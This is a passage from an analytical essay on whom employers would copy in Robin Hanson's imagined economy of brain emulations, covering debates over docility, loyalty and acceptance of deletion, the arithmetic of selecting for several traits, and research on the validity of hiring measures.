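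Before checking any of the details in *The Age of Em*, Caplan estimated on Econlib that at least 90 percent of those details would be wrong if owners copied robot-like people and treated them as slaves. Hanson did not think docility mattered much for most of the book, and challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. He reported the results on Econlib and lowered his estimate to 80 percent, though he admitted he did not quite know how to score the exercise.

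Hanson did his own count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. Of the 23 passages Caplan had commented on, Hanson excluded two that he thought Caplan had misread, one that was a dispute about the word "participate", and one that Caplan had said he could not judge. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted seven and rejected 12 (63 percent). He had called three of the seven "very vague, but ok".

Neither percentage measures the book's accuracy, since there is no economy of emulations to compare it with. Hanson attributes six of the 12 rejections to Caplan's belief that emulations would be robot-like. For example, Hanson had suggested that workers who never fall physically ill might plead temporary mental illness to escape social expectations, and Caplan replied that robot-like workers would not make excuses. Hanson attributes two more to Caplan's belief that emulations would always be slaves. Eight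 of the 19 judgements therefore depended on docility or slavery, so who gets copied matters more to the book's details than Hanson had assumed when he proposed the test.

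## Bostrom, Shulman and Alexander: selection would go on to reshape motives

Hanson and Caplan disagree about whom employers or owners would copy, but both focus on that initial choice. Other writers think selection would continue long afterward. Whoever pays for the copies can keep choosing among them based on their motives and feelings as well as their abilities.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described a future he called "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People enjoy jokes, sport, art and parenting for their own sake because these tastes helped their ancestors leave descendants. Bostrom saw no good reason to be confident that the tastes would keep helping people do so. If nobody limited copying and incomes fell close to subsistence, the minds that spread fastest might do nothing but drab work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output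 measure".

Bostrom assumed that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and would happily give up leisure to make more. A ban on altering emulations would therefore not be enough to keep such minds out, because the first volunteers might already include these people.

Those who value leisure might survive all the same. If they kept their property, they could live on it indefinitely as a shrinking share of the population. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because the workers would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

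Bostrom considered whether play and art might last because they advertise qualities that are hard to see, as a peacock's tail advertises health. He doubted that this would save them, because much display in nature serves to attract mates and emulations would reproduce by copying. An auditor might also be able to inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities, much as lenders today rely on bank statements rather than signs of wealth. This second point is stronger than Bostrom made it, because an employer considering the five-thousandth copy of a lawyer can look up how the other copies performed and learns little from her wit at the interview.

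Bostrom's remedy was to tax minds that lack such tastes and subsidise those that have them. A country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals, so he thought only a single authority with no outside competitors could sustain the policy. He claimed only that nobody had good grounds for ruling out the bleak future, not that it was likely.

### Willing service and spare income

Ten years later, in his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom came closer to discussing whom an employer would pick. According to *Superintelligence 18*, the notes and discussion of an online reading group on the book, he suggested that digital workers might live much like slaves even if nobody legally owned them, and that selection might favour minds that like such a life. Much of the legal dispute between Hanson and Caplan would then matter less, because employers would not need to guard or own willing workers.

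The group also discussed a more extreme worker, who gives her employer everything she earns beyond her running costs. One participant called selecting for this trait "fanciful and not very relevant", because workers on wages near subsistence have almost nothing to give. On this view, the trait that matters in a low-wage economy is willingness to be copied, knowing the copies will earn little. If many people are willing, employers need not search hard for them.

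The strength of this objection depends on the gap between wages and costs. In a review of Hanson's book, Peter McCluskey asked whether wages would settle 50 percent above subsistence or only 1 percent, and thought Hanson was hinting at 50. If hardware and power cost $50 a day, as assumed earlier, and the going wage is $50.50, a lawyer who gives back her surplus saves the employer 50 cents a day. The employer could do as well by finding somebody 1 percent more productive. If the wage is $75, she gives back $25, and matching that would take a lawyer who is 50 percent more productive. At the top of Hanson's range, where wages are four times costs, generosity would be worth as much as a fourfold gain in ability. The trait is therefore hardly worth looking for if wages are barely above subsistence, but it could be very valuable if they are somewhat higher.

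It is unclear whether anyone has the trait. A second participant argued that emulations would keep the evolved human resistance to giving away labour for nothing. But someone else pointed out that the employer might be the worker's own clan, so working for free would be more like helping relatives. A surplus is also most likely to exist in a clan that limits its numbers.

### Copies that accept deletion

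In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Most of a superorganism's advantage comes from its members not objecting to being deleted.

Shulman's first example is saving a worker's state at her peak. Each short contract can then go to a fresh copy of that state, and deleting the copy afterwards frees the hardware for the next one. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, such as a legal case, someone could save a new state after the lawyer has read the file and start later copies from there.

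Fresh copies lose much of their advantage if they fight for their lives, as a lawyer would if she spent the last ten minutes of her hour pleading for another hour or hiding a copy of her own file. Shulman argues that when lineages compete for hardware and wages barely cover costs, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid another. An owner or lender choosing a template would have the same reason to prefer someone who does not mind their copies being ended. Shulman expected the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable values and a suitable view of personal identity.

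Such people may not be rare. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. He notes that the question is about one's own successor. A copy facing deletion has to be content that other copies will carry on, which is more demanding. He adds that a person can think deletion is death and still accept it, like a soldier who would die for her country, even a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her life's projects.

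An employer today has to guess at loyalty from references and a few years of behaviour. Shulman proposed putting copies from one saved state through exhaustive psychological tests and staged temptations, and observing their software directly. If 3,000 copies each get a different, convincing chance to sell a client's secrets and none takes it, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one copy in 1,000 would betray a client in similar situations. That still allows for almost 1,000 disloyal copies in a workforce of a million, but the tester could run three million trials instead, which would lower the limit to about one copy in a million if none failed.

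These tests may be hard to make convincing. Every copy remembers what the template knew, including that her clan runs such tests, so she may behave well because she suspects one. That suspicion also helps the owner when she is at work, as long as she can never be sure that a temptation is real. It helps less with rare opportunities that are hard to stage, such as a war or the collapse of the firm. Inspecting the software directly might show why she behaves well, but only if people understood emulated minds far better than Hanson expects.

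Tests of a saved state are also weak evidence of how a copy will behave after twenty years of other experiences. Shulman proposed to solve this by deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh one from the same state. Each copy would then have to stay loyal only until it was deleted. If copies run for one day, a tester can watch thousands of them for the full day.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that Shulman was treating a mind's values like a small file that could easily be kept the same in every copy. Hanson doubted that anyone could separate values from the rest of a large mind so easily. He added that genetic and cultural evolution have long been adapting people to loyal teams, so pushing loyalty further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Constantly replacing copies also has a drawback, because copies that stay in different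 jobs adapt to them, and there may be no way to merge what they learn into one mind. A template that is best on average may do each job worse than a copy that has specialised in it.

The objection about values is much stronger against building loyalty into a mind than against looking for people who are already loyal. An owner who finds a loyal person and tests her copies does not need to know where in her brain the loyalty is. The loss of agility matters more to a search, because it would make people who are both very loyal and very able harder to find.

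Hanson also thought ordinary contracts could deliver most of what Shulman wanted. Before she is copied, a lawyer can agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. He conceded that this would select for people who accept such deals peacefully, though much less strongly than a superorganism would select for devotion. A contract can give the owner the right to end a copy at a set time, but it cannot make her work well shortly beforehand. On the choice of template, Hanson and Shulman both expect selection for calm about deletion, and disagree mainly about whether it would extend to loyalty.

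### The mood that pays

Willingness to serve and to be deleted is not evidence of how the work feels. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warned readers not to judge this by imagining themselves working endlessly without their families. He also thought it largely irrelevant that emulations might work longer hours or be free from illness, because the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery would make mood easy to adjust. Owners of capital would choose whichever mood brought the best return.

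One argument for optimism starts from surveys in which most people in most countries call themselves at least quite happy. If moderate happiness has usually helped people to succeed, it might help emulations too. Bostrom replied that what helped hunter-gatherers may not help edited minds in virtual offices. Perhaps people evolved to be cheerful because cheerfulness showed others that they were healthy and well liked. In that case, people may be happier than efficient work requires, and an emulation's owner would have a reason to reduce its happiness.

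Bostrom then asked whether "glad souls dissipate more energy than glum ones". Joyful workers may be more prone to flights of fancy, which most employers would not want. The most productive attitude in most jobs might be a sullen or anxious fixation on finishing without mistakes. It might instead be "joyful eagerness", in which case the emulation economy could be close to paradise. He insisted that we do not know which, and wanted somebody to keep the power to intervene if things went badly.

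Bostrom's argument seems to depend on the claim that mood is easy to adjust, which Hanson would dispute. But an owner could choose a mood without adjusting it, because a clan's archive of saved states would hold the same lawyer on thousands of different mornings. An employer could try copies from each morning and keep whichever did best. The best mood might depend on the job, with worry suited to checking a contract for errors and cheerfulness to negotiating it. For copies that last only a few hours, the starting mood may matter more than the template's general temperament. A copy that works for thirty years will have bad mornings whatever state she started in, so temperament still matters for long jobs.

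### Altering the people chosen

In his review on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander worried that employers would go beyond picking moods. In response to Hanson's suggestion that some emulations might weaken their interest in sex, Alexander remarked that he could already do this with a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil. He expected it to happen "about ten minutes after" the era began.

Two other adjustments troubled Alexander more. The first is stimulants such as Adderall, which focus people on their task. Their main drawbacks, addiction and damage to health, hardly matter for a worker who has no body and can be restored from a backup. Alexander imagined a contract-drafting emulation who begins to wonder about philosophy at work. He thought her employer would raise her simulated dose rather than dismiss her. The second adjustment is control over the brain's reward centres. A boss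 with that control would have more power over a worker than any slave owner ever had. Combined with stimulants, it could produce people who never think, or want to think, about anything except the job.

Employers could obtain consent to alter workers' minds by selecting whom to copy. As Alexander reads Hanson, it would not matter if 99 percent of people were horrified by some practice, because employers could copy the 1 percent who accept it. Willingness to be altered would then be one of the most valuable traits a template could have. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, a participant argued that such people would be easy to find once wages were low, because some workers would accept extensive changes to their minds if the alternative were starvation, in return for little more than a promise that they would not end up in abject pain.

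Alexander thought this process would end in an economy with no human purposes left. In *Ascended Economy?* he describes algorithm-run banks lending to algorithm-run companies, which make goods for other such companies. He saw almost no interesting difference between that economy and a world of fully adjusted emulations, whom he expected to be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman".

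Hanson quoted that line on Overcoming Bias and replied that Alexander had too little respect for how human minds work. He argued that breaks and friendships are useful, and that all the parts of the mind arose because they helped our ancestors compete. Engineers would therefore do better to repair and repurpose those parts than to throw most of them out. He used Alexander as his example, since Alexander has a demanding full-time job and still writes long essays. Hanson doubted that drugs to suppress sexual thoughts and mental wandering would make him much more productive overall, and said an emulation economy would want many copies of him "pretty much just as he is".

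This is a good argument against stripping a mind down all at once, but a weaker one against making many small changes. A reader commenting on the reply pointed out that if researchers produced a version of a worker that did the same job with 10 percent less computing, it could take over a whole industry, and a licence fee of 5 percent of wages would bring them a large profit. By Hanson's own reasoning, a gain of 2 percent is enough to displace a whole department, and the better lawyer could be an altered copy of the old one.

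The researchers would not need to understand the brain to do this. Shulman suggested altering copies more or less by trial and error, in ways that mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expected most of the altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill. The researchers would delete those and keep the few that worked better, which could be the starting point for a later round.

Trial and error is slow, however, when the harm is slow to appear. An experimenter can learn within a day whether a change helps a copy through a day's work, but to learn whether it ruins her judgement over thirty years, he has to run her for thirty years of her own time, which is expensive even on fast hardware. The changes Alexander fears would therefore probably come first to short-lived copies. Hanson's plumber, who remembers two hours of work a day, could keep his evenings, his friends and his wandering mind,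 while the thousand copies made each morning ran on simulated stimulants until their job was done. Those copies do nearly all the clan's work, so minds altered in the way Alexander expects could do most of it even if the plumber himself never changed.

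## How far selection can push several traits at once

Caplan's humble workaholic and Shulman's copy who accepts deletion both combine great ability with an unusual temperament. Whether anyone could find such people depends partly on arithmetic. The simplest case to calculate is a search for a single trait.

A bigger search finds a better person, but the gains shrink quickly. If a trait follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of 10 billion about 6.4. Searching ten million times as many people only doubles the distance above the mean. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations for the expected best of *n* candidates, where ln is the natural logarithm. The limit holds even if the candidates resemble one another, as members of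 one profession might.

In *Boost For Being Best*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson used such figures to estimate how far ahead the best clan would be. He assumed that productivity, like wages, varies log-normally, so each standard deviation multiplies output by the same factor. He concluded that the best person in the world at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, over 3 percent more productive than the second best, and 5 percent more productive than the third.

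A log-normal spread of about 0.23 reproduces all of these figures. Each standard deviation then multiplies output by *e*^0.23, or about 1.26, so a worker 6.4 standard deviations above the median produces 4.4 times as much as the median worker. If the median lawyer drafts two contracts a day, the best drafts nearly nine. Hanson puts the average gap between the best and the second best at 0.147 standard deviations, which gives the best a lead of 3.4 percent. The third best is another 0.075 standard deviations behind, so the best leads the third best by 5.2 percent.

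With a lead of 3.4 percent, the best clan could take about 20 minutes of extra leisure in a ten-hour working day and still match the second best. If those two clans agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the best could take 30 minutes and the second best 10. Hanson thinks 20 minutes is an underestimate, partly because employers would want people of certain ages, which shrinks the pool, and the leaders of a smaller pool are further apart. Among 1,000 candidates, the best leads by about 0.29 standard deviations, although she is only about twice as productive as the median. At Hanson's spread, that lead is 7 percent, or about 40 minutes a day. If the gaps between clans were like those between the world's five richest people, each about 10 percent richer than the next, the best clan could take an extra hour. A reader objected that a clan might spend its surplus on something other than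 leisure, and Hanson agreed.

Such a small lead also limits how much output an employer can give up for a better temperament. An employer who gives up 4 percent of output for a more docile lawyer gets one less productive than a lawyer from the second-best clan.

### Three traits in one person

Suppose a chooser wants productivity, docility and love of work equally, and ranks everyone by the sum of the three, each measured in standard deviations. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two of the traits. The variance of the sum, which is the square of its standard deviation, is 3 + 6*ρ*. The best of 10 billion people therefore has a total of about 6.4 × √(3 + 6*ρ*). On average each trait supplies a third of this, so each reaches

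6.4 × √((1 + 2*ρ*)/3)

standard deviations above the mean. For 1,000 volunteers, 3.2 replaces 6.4.

| What the chooser selects on | Best of 10 billion | Best of 1,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| One trait only | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Three traits, correlation 0.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Three traits, correlation 0 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Three traits, correlation −0.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The correlations among three traits cannot all be below −0.5. If all three equal −0.5, everyone has the same total, so there are no differences in the total to select on.

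Only about one person in 9,000 is 3.7 standard deviations above average on any given trait. But at Hanson's spread, someone that far above average in productivity produces 2.3 times as much as the median person, while the most productive person alive produces 4.4 times as much. Weighting all three traits equally would therefore cut output by nearly half compared with choosing for productivity alone. The person chosen would probably also be uneven, perhaps at 4.5 on one trait, 3.9 on another and 2.7 on the third.

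Few employers would value the three traits equally. If the traits are uncorrelated, the squares of the selected person's expected scores, measured in standard deviations above average, add up to about 41 (6.4 squared), whatever weights the employer uses. If productivity counts three times as much as each of the other traits, the person selected scores about 5.8 on productivity and 1.9 on both docility and love of work. She produces 13 percent less than the most productive person but is more docile than about 97 percent of people. Selecting for moderate docility therefore sacrifices little productivity, but the loss grows steeply as the employer selects for more.

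Gignac (2025) simulated a similar search for people who are intelligent, conscientious and emotionally stable in *The number of exceptional people*. Conscientiousness and stability were correlated at 0.42, while intelligence was almost unrelated to either. About 16 percent of the simulated people were above average on all three traits, but fewer than 85 in a million were at least two standard deviations above average on all three. If the traits were uncorrelated, that figure would be about 12 in a million. At Gignac's rate, a world of 10 billion would contain up to 850,000 such people, but a random sample of 1,000 volunteers would have only about a one in twelve chance of including one. The simulation did not include docility.

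The top scorer on one trait is rarely the top scorer on another, even when the traits are correlated. Gwern Branwen, whose *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* is Hanson's source for the gaps between the best performers, simulated how strong the correlation must be for the same person to have an even chance of coming first on both. It must be about 0.78 with 10 candidates and about 0.91 with 100. For any correlation below 1, the chance falls towards zero as the pool grows.

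If productivity and docility had a correlation of 0.2, the most productive of 10 billion people would on average be 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in docility. That would make her more docile than nine people in ten, but about a billion people would be more docile than her. If the correlation were −0.2, she would be less docile than nine in ten. Branwen warns against concluding from such cases that one trait does not matter to the other. For example, height helps in basketball even though the tallest player is not the best.

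### Weak tests and repeated trials

So far the chooser has measured each trait without error, but real hiring measures are imperfect. A measure's validity is its correlation with later performance, and a test with a validity of 0.5 halves the expected gain. The top scorer among 10 billion people would then average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in actual productivity, the same as the best of 1,000 volunteers found with a perfect test. The top scorer among 1,000 volunteers would average 1.6. If the chooser wanted three uncorrelated traits equally and had such a test for each, the volunteer with the highest combined score would average 0.9 on each trait.

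Copying could make tests more accurate, because much of the error in a test is luck: a candidate may have slept badly or drawn an easy case. A tester could start nine copies from one saved state, give each a separate trial and average the results. If each trial has a validity of 0.5 and the errors are independent, the average of nine trials has a validity of 0.87, and the average of 30 has 0.95.

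An employer cannot repeat a trial with an ordinary applicant starting from the same state, because she learns from the first trial. *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), an analysis of employee ratings over time, separates the reliability of a rating from the stability of the performance itself. Two ratings a year apart may differ because the rater was careless or because the employee changed. If the ratings are of copies that all start from the same state, only the rater's carelessness can explain a difference.

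Copies can be tried out only after a person has been scanned, so a chooser would probably use an ordinary test first. Suppose everyone in the world took a test with a validity of 0.5 and the 1,000 top scorers all agreed to be scanned. Their productivity would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean but still vary a good deal. Enough trials of their copies would find the most productive of them, at about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by the test alone would give 3.2, so the trials make up most of the loss from the test's errors.

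Repeated trials cannot remove an error that every trial shares, such as the error from using trial contracts that are simpler than the real ones.

### Volunteers select themselves

Early choosers would have to select from volunteers, who are not a random sample. Suppose volunteers are, on average, one standard deviation more willing to be copied than other people. The most willing of 1,000 volunteers would then be 4.2 standard deviations above the average for other people, which matches the most willing of more than 50,000 people picked at random.

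But self-selection may lower the average productivity of volunteers. A lawyer at the peak of her career has more to lose from a scan that destroys her brain than someone whose career has failed. If volunteers average half a standard deviation below the general population in productivity, the best of 1,000 reaches 2.7 standard deviations above the population average instead of 3.2. Cryonics patients, whom Hanson expects to be among the first people scanned, may avoid this problem because they no longer have a career to lose.

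Admission rules can also make two traits appear to conflict when they do not. Suppose ability and docility are uncorrelated, and a scanning project accepts the tenth of its applicants with the highest total of the two. Among those accepted, the correlation is about −0.7, because most people weak on one trait got in by being strong on the other. A researcher who studied only this group would conclude that able people tend to be stubborn. Evidence from a firm's staff may exaggerate the conflict in the same way if the firm hires people either for their brilliance or for being easy to manage.

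### Are the best performers further ahead than a bell curve allows?

Hanson's spread of 0.23 may be too narrow for lawyers. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) puts the standard deviation of output at about 19 percent of the mean in the simplest jobs, 32 percent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 percent in the most complex, excluding sales jobs, where it was larger. If output is log-normal, 48 percent corresponds to a spread of about 0.46, twice Hanson's. The best of 10 billion people would then produce about 18 times as much as the median person and 7 percent more than the second best.

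Some researchers think the differences are larger still. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They tested whether a bell curve or a power law fitted the data better. In a power law, the number of people above a given level falls by a fixed factor each time the level doubles. The power law fitted better in most samples, including all 54 fields of research. Among 25,006 authors in agriculture, a bell curve predicted that about 35 would have ten or more articles in the leading journals, but 460 did. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, it predicted that five would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did.

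Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that these results might come from the measures used. They argued that a measure must meet seven conditions before it can support conclusions about how performance varies. For example, it must reflect behaviour and combine several kinds of it. Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, describes their key demonstration as sampling only the upper tail of a bell curve. Such a sample is lopsided, with most people near the cutoff and a few far above it.

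This criticism applies to the study of researchers, because it included only people who had published at least once in one of their field's top five journals and left out anyone who had tried and failed to do so. O'Boyle and Aguinis had a good reason to leave out supervisors' ratings, since firms often instruct supervisors to rate on a bell curve. But counts of awards and articles depend on opportunity and career length as well as on how well someone works.

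Aguinis later helped revise the finding. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven curves across 229 samples and found that a curve with an exponential tail, which thins out much faster than a power law, best described 75 percent of them. In their illustration of a pure power law with 1,000 workers, the top tenth produce 99.5 percent of the output, and the best worker produces over seven times as much as the second best. If output instead followed an exponential curve across 10 billion people, the best worker would produce about 34 times as much as the median but only about 4 percent more than the second best. Hanson's estimate of the best worker's lead over the second best therefore fits the exponential curve better than his estimate of the lead over the median.

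Recent studies of scientists disagree about the upper tail of productivity. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimated researchers' underlying productivity, not just their output, and found a power law among the top 20 percent and the top 1 percent, with exponents of about 2 to 3. At those values, the best would typically be 26 to 41 percent more productive than the second best. But extending the curve to 10 billion people would make the best person more than a thousand times as productive as someone who just reached the top fifth, so the power law very likely stops holding at some point. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) found that a log-normal curve fit its scientists' productivity much better than a power law.

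A reader commenting on *How much does performance differ between people* points out that you can't tell how much the top few matter just from knowing that a distribution is heavy-tailed. Log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense, yet at Hanson's spread the top 1 percent of workers produce only about 1.8 percent of the output.

When choosing whom to copy, the cause of a worker's lead matters as much as its size, because a copy inherits skill but not luck. Joo and colleagues link each curve to a way people get ahead. Exponential tails suggest that some people produce more than others at each opportunity, and a copy should keep that advantage. Log-normal curves suggest that early success feeds later success, so a lucky start can put someone permanently ahead of a faster worker. Power laws suggest that people get ahead through rare, unpredictable leaps. If either of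 the last two explanations is right, a search based on career records will often pick lucky people, and trials of their copies would reveal the mistake.

Heavy tails would also change whom a search for several traits finds. With bell curves, the person with the highest total is usually well above average on all three traits, but with power laws that person is nearly always extraordinary on one and fairly ordinary on the others. If productivity has a heavy tail and temperament does not, the search will nearly always pick someone for their productivity.

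### What docility would cost

A lawyer who needs a full-time minder is very expensive, but once she needs no minder, making her more docile saves nothing. Ranking people by their total score across traits ignores this, because it treats every extra bit of docility as equally useful. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012) notes that hiring from the top of a ranked list rests on a similar assumption, that performance rises in a straight line with the trait. An employer would do better to set a minimum for docility and take the most productive person who meets it.

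Suppose candidates must be in the top tenth for both docility and love of work, and that these two traits and productivity are all uncorrelated. Of 10 billion people, 100 million qualify. The most productive of them is about 5.7 standard deviations above the average and, given Hanson's spread in productivity, produces 15 percent less than the most productive person overall. If candidates must be in the top thousandth on both traits, only 10,000 people qualify and the loss rises to about 45 percent. Among 1,000 volunteers, even the top-tenth rule leaves about ten people, and the most productive of them produces roughly a third less than the most productive volunteer.

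These productivity losses favour Hanson's forecast over Caplan's. An employer can get a cooperative and willing worker without giving up much productivity, and Hanson already expects his workers to be agreeable and fond of their jobs. Selecting for the robot-like servant in Caplan's forecast sacrifices far more productivity, especially at the start, when there are few volunteers to choose from. An owner would choose such a worker only if extreme docility saved about as much as the lost output was worth. The loss is larger in complex jobs, where a spread of 0.46 raises the productivity lost under the top-tenth rule from 15 percent to 27 percent.

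These estimates also support at least the mildest form of Shulman's position. If a third of people could calmly accept the deletion of a copy, as his survey of philosophers loosely suggests, requiring that attitude would reduce output by about 4 percent in a search of 10 billion people and about 7 percent among 1,000 volunteers. An employer would gladly accept that loss, since fresh copies might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. Total devotion to an employer is probably much rarer, and the loss from requiring it would be closer to that for Caplan's servant.

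All these losses would be larger if temperament and productivity were negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.2 between productivity and each of the other two traits, the top-tenth rule would reduce output by about 30 percent instead of 15.

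## Which traits predict job performance

Before a volunteer is scanned, an employer can judge her only by the tests, interviews and records that firms use today. To estimate a measure's validity, personnel psychologists usually give it to a group of workers, ask supervisors to rate them, and correlate the scores with the ratings. Tests of general mental ability, which set problems in reasoning, have lower validity than many people expect. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 workers, and found an average validity of 0.16 before any corrections.

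The raw figure is too low, partly because supervisors are poor judges. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people at about 0.61 in ordinary jobs and 0.46 in management. To estimate how well a test would predict perfectly accurate ratings, psychologists divide its validity by the square root of that correlation. With a correlation of 0.6 between supervisors' ratings, a raw validity of 0.25 becomes 0.32.

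The other problem is that a firm can rate only the people it hired. Suppose a law firm hires only applicants with very high scores on a reasoning test. Its lawyers then all reason well, and the small differences between them hardly affect their work. The test will look useless, even if it kept out hundreds of people who would have failed. Psychologists call this range restriction. To correct for it, they need *U*, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. A validity of *r* then becomes

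*rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)).

If the lawyers' scores vary as much as the applicants' did, the correlation stays at 0.32. If the lawyers' standard deviation is 86 percent of the applicants', the corrected correlation is 0.37, and if it is 67 percent, 0.45. Researchers seldom know how much the applicants' scores varied, so the corrected correlation often depends on an estimate.

### Two rankings of hiring measures

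Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing workers and put general mental ability near the top, with a validity of 0.51. A 2022 revision by Sackett and three colleagues lowered most of the figures and ranked structured interviews first. In these interviews, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers by a fixed standard.

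| Hiring measure | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Life and work history, scored by formula | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness test | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

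The revision rests on a difference between two kinds of study. In one kind, a firm uses a test to choose among applicants and later rates the people it hired, so range restriction can be severe. In the other, researchers give the test to workers the firm has already hired by some other method. That method narrows the range of test scores only slightly unless it correlates with the test at about 0.7 or more, and different hiring methods usually correlate at 0.5 or less. About 80 percent of the studies were of existing workers, but earlier summaries had corrected every study by an amount that came from the studies of applicants.

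Validities vary widely around these averages, with the middle 80 percent for structured interviews ranging from 0.18 to 0.66 across settings. Employers can predict performance better by combining measures. Sackett and colleagues calculate that six measures together, including interviews, integrity tests and ability tests, have a validity of 0.61. At that validity, the top scorer among 1,000 volunteers would perform, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.4 for the top scorer on a structured interview alone.

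Most of the measures at the top of the new list test people on something close to the job. An employer who runs trials of a volunteer's copies does the same thing more thoroughly, and would have little need to know her personality. But work samples are no use for a twenty-year-old student who has not yet learned the job. Sackett and colleagues still consider ability the best available predictor where training is long and expensive, so it would matter most in the later scans of young people that Hanson expects.

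### Is the lower figure for ability right?

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, complained that the revision assumed without checking that existing workers' scores vary almost as much as applicants'. Most of the evidence on ability comes from a test battery that the United States Employment Service gave to workers in hundreds of jobs. John Hunter had compared the spread of scores within each job with the spread across all jobs, and estimated that workers' standard deviation was 67 percent of applicants'. With corrections of this kind, Ones and Viswesvaran put the validity of ability at 0.74 in professional and managerial jobs (raw figure 0.32) and 0.39 in unskilled ones (raw figure 0.13).

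Sackett's group then checked this in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* by applying Hunter's method to a newer set of studies, which used the same battery and covered about 38,000 people. They allowed for the fact that applicants for one job vary about 10 percent less than the whole workforce. The applicants' estimated spread was only 6 percent larger than the workers'. A reanalysis of the older reports, with the same allowance, put the workers' standard deviation at 86 percent of the applicants'. They also cited a review whose results follow the pattern their argument implies. Ability had a raw validity of 0.34 among existing workers, 0.30 among people who were tested before the rating period but whose scores were not used to hire them, and 0.26 where the firm had used the test to hire.

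Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, still object to leaving a whole class of studies uncorrected. They say the standard deviation of workers' ability test scores is typically 70-odd percent of applicants', and that range restriction has a large effect when hiring is very selective. Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favour correction whenever researchers have the information to do it. The decision to correct matters a great deal for demanding jobs. Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, defend an estimate of 0.88 for the most complex jobs, corrected from a raw correlation of 0.23.

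The corrected average for this century's studies is 0.22. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, suggest that the average has declined because employers increasingly use degrees as a rough test of ability, which makes the applicants for any one job more alike in ability. They analyzed 649 validity figures from four periods and found that ability accounted for as much as 42.3 percent of the variation in performance in old data (a correlation of 0.65) and as little as 2.6 percent in recent data (0.16).

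If Steel and Fariborzi are right, the best estimate of how well an ability test predicts job performance depends on whom the employer is choosing among. A thousand volunteers who are all qualified lawyers have already passed several tests of ability, so another will add little. Ability varies far more across the whole world than in any modern applicant pool, so in a worldwide search the test's correlation with job performance should be higher than 0.22.

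Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, suggest that supervisors' ratings may be the wrong thing to predict, which seems to me a different and more serious problem. In one set of studies, ability correlated 0.27 with ratings but 0.49 with scores on hands-on tests of the job.

The hands-on tests mostly involved tasks that a trained observer could check step by step. An employer who pays by the contract cares more about output than about a supervisor's opinion, so ability probably matters more in choosing a template than one would infer from 0.22. Sackett and colleagues reply that such tests show what people can do at full effort for a short time, while ratings reflect months of ordinary effort. That distinction strengthens the case for ability with Hanson's plumber, whose copies start rested and work only two hours.

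The critics still hold their position, and several of them co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which argues for continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions. The newer test-battery data make Hunter's large correction hard to defend as a general rule, but they do not establish how well ability predicts actual job performance.

### Personality

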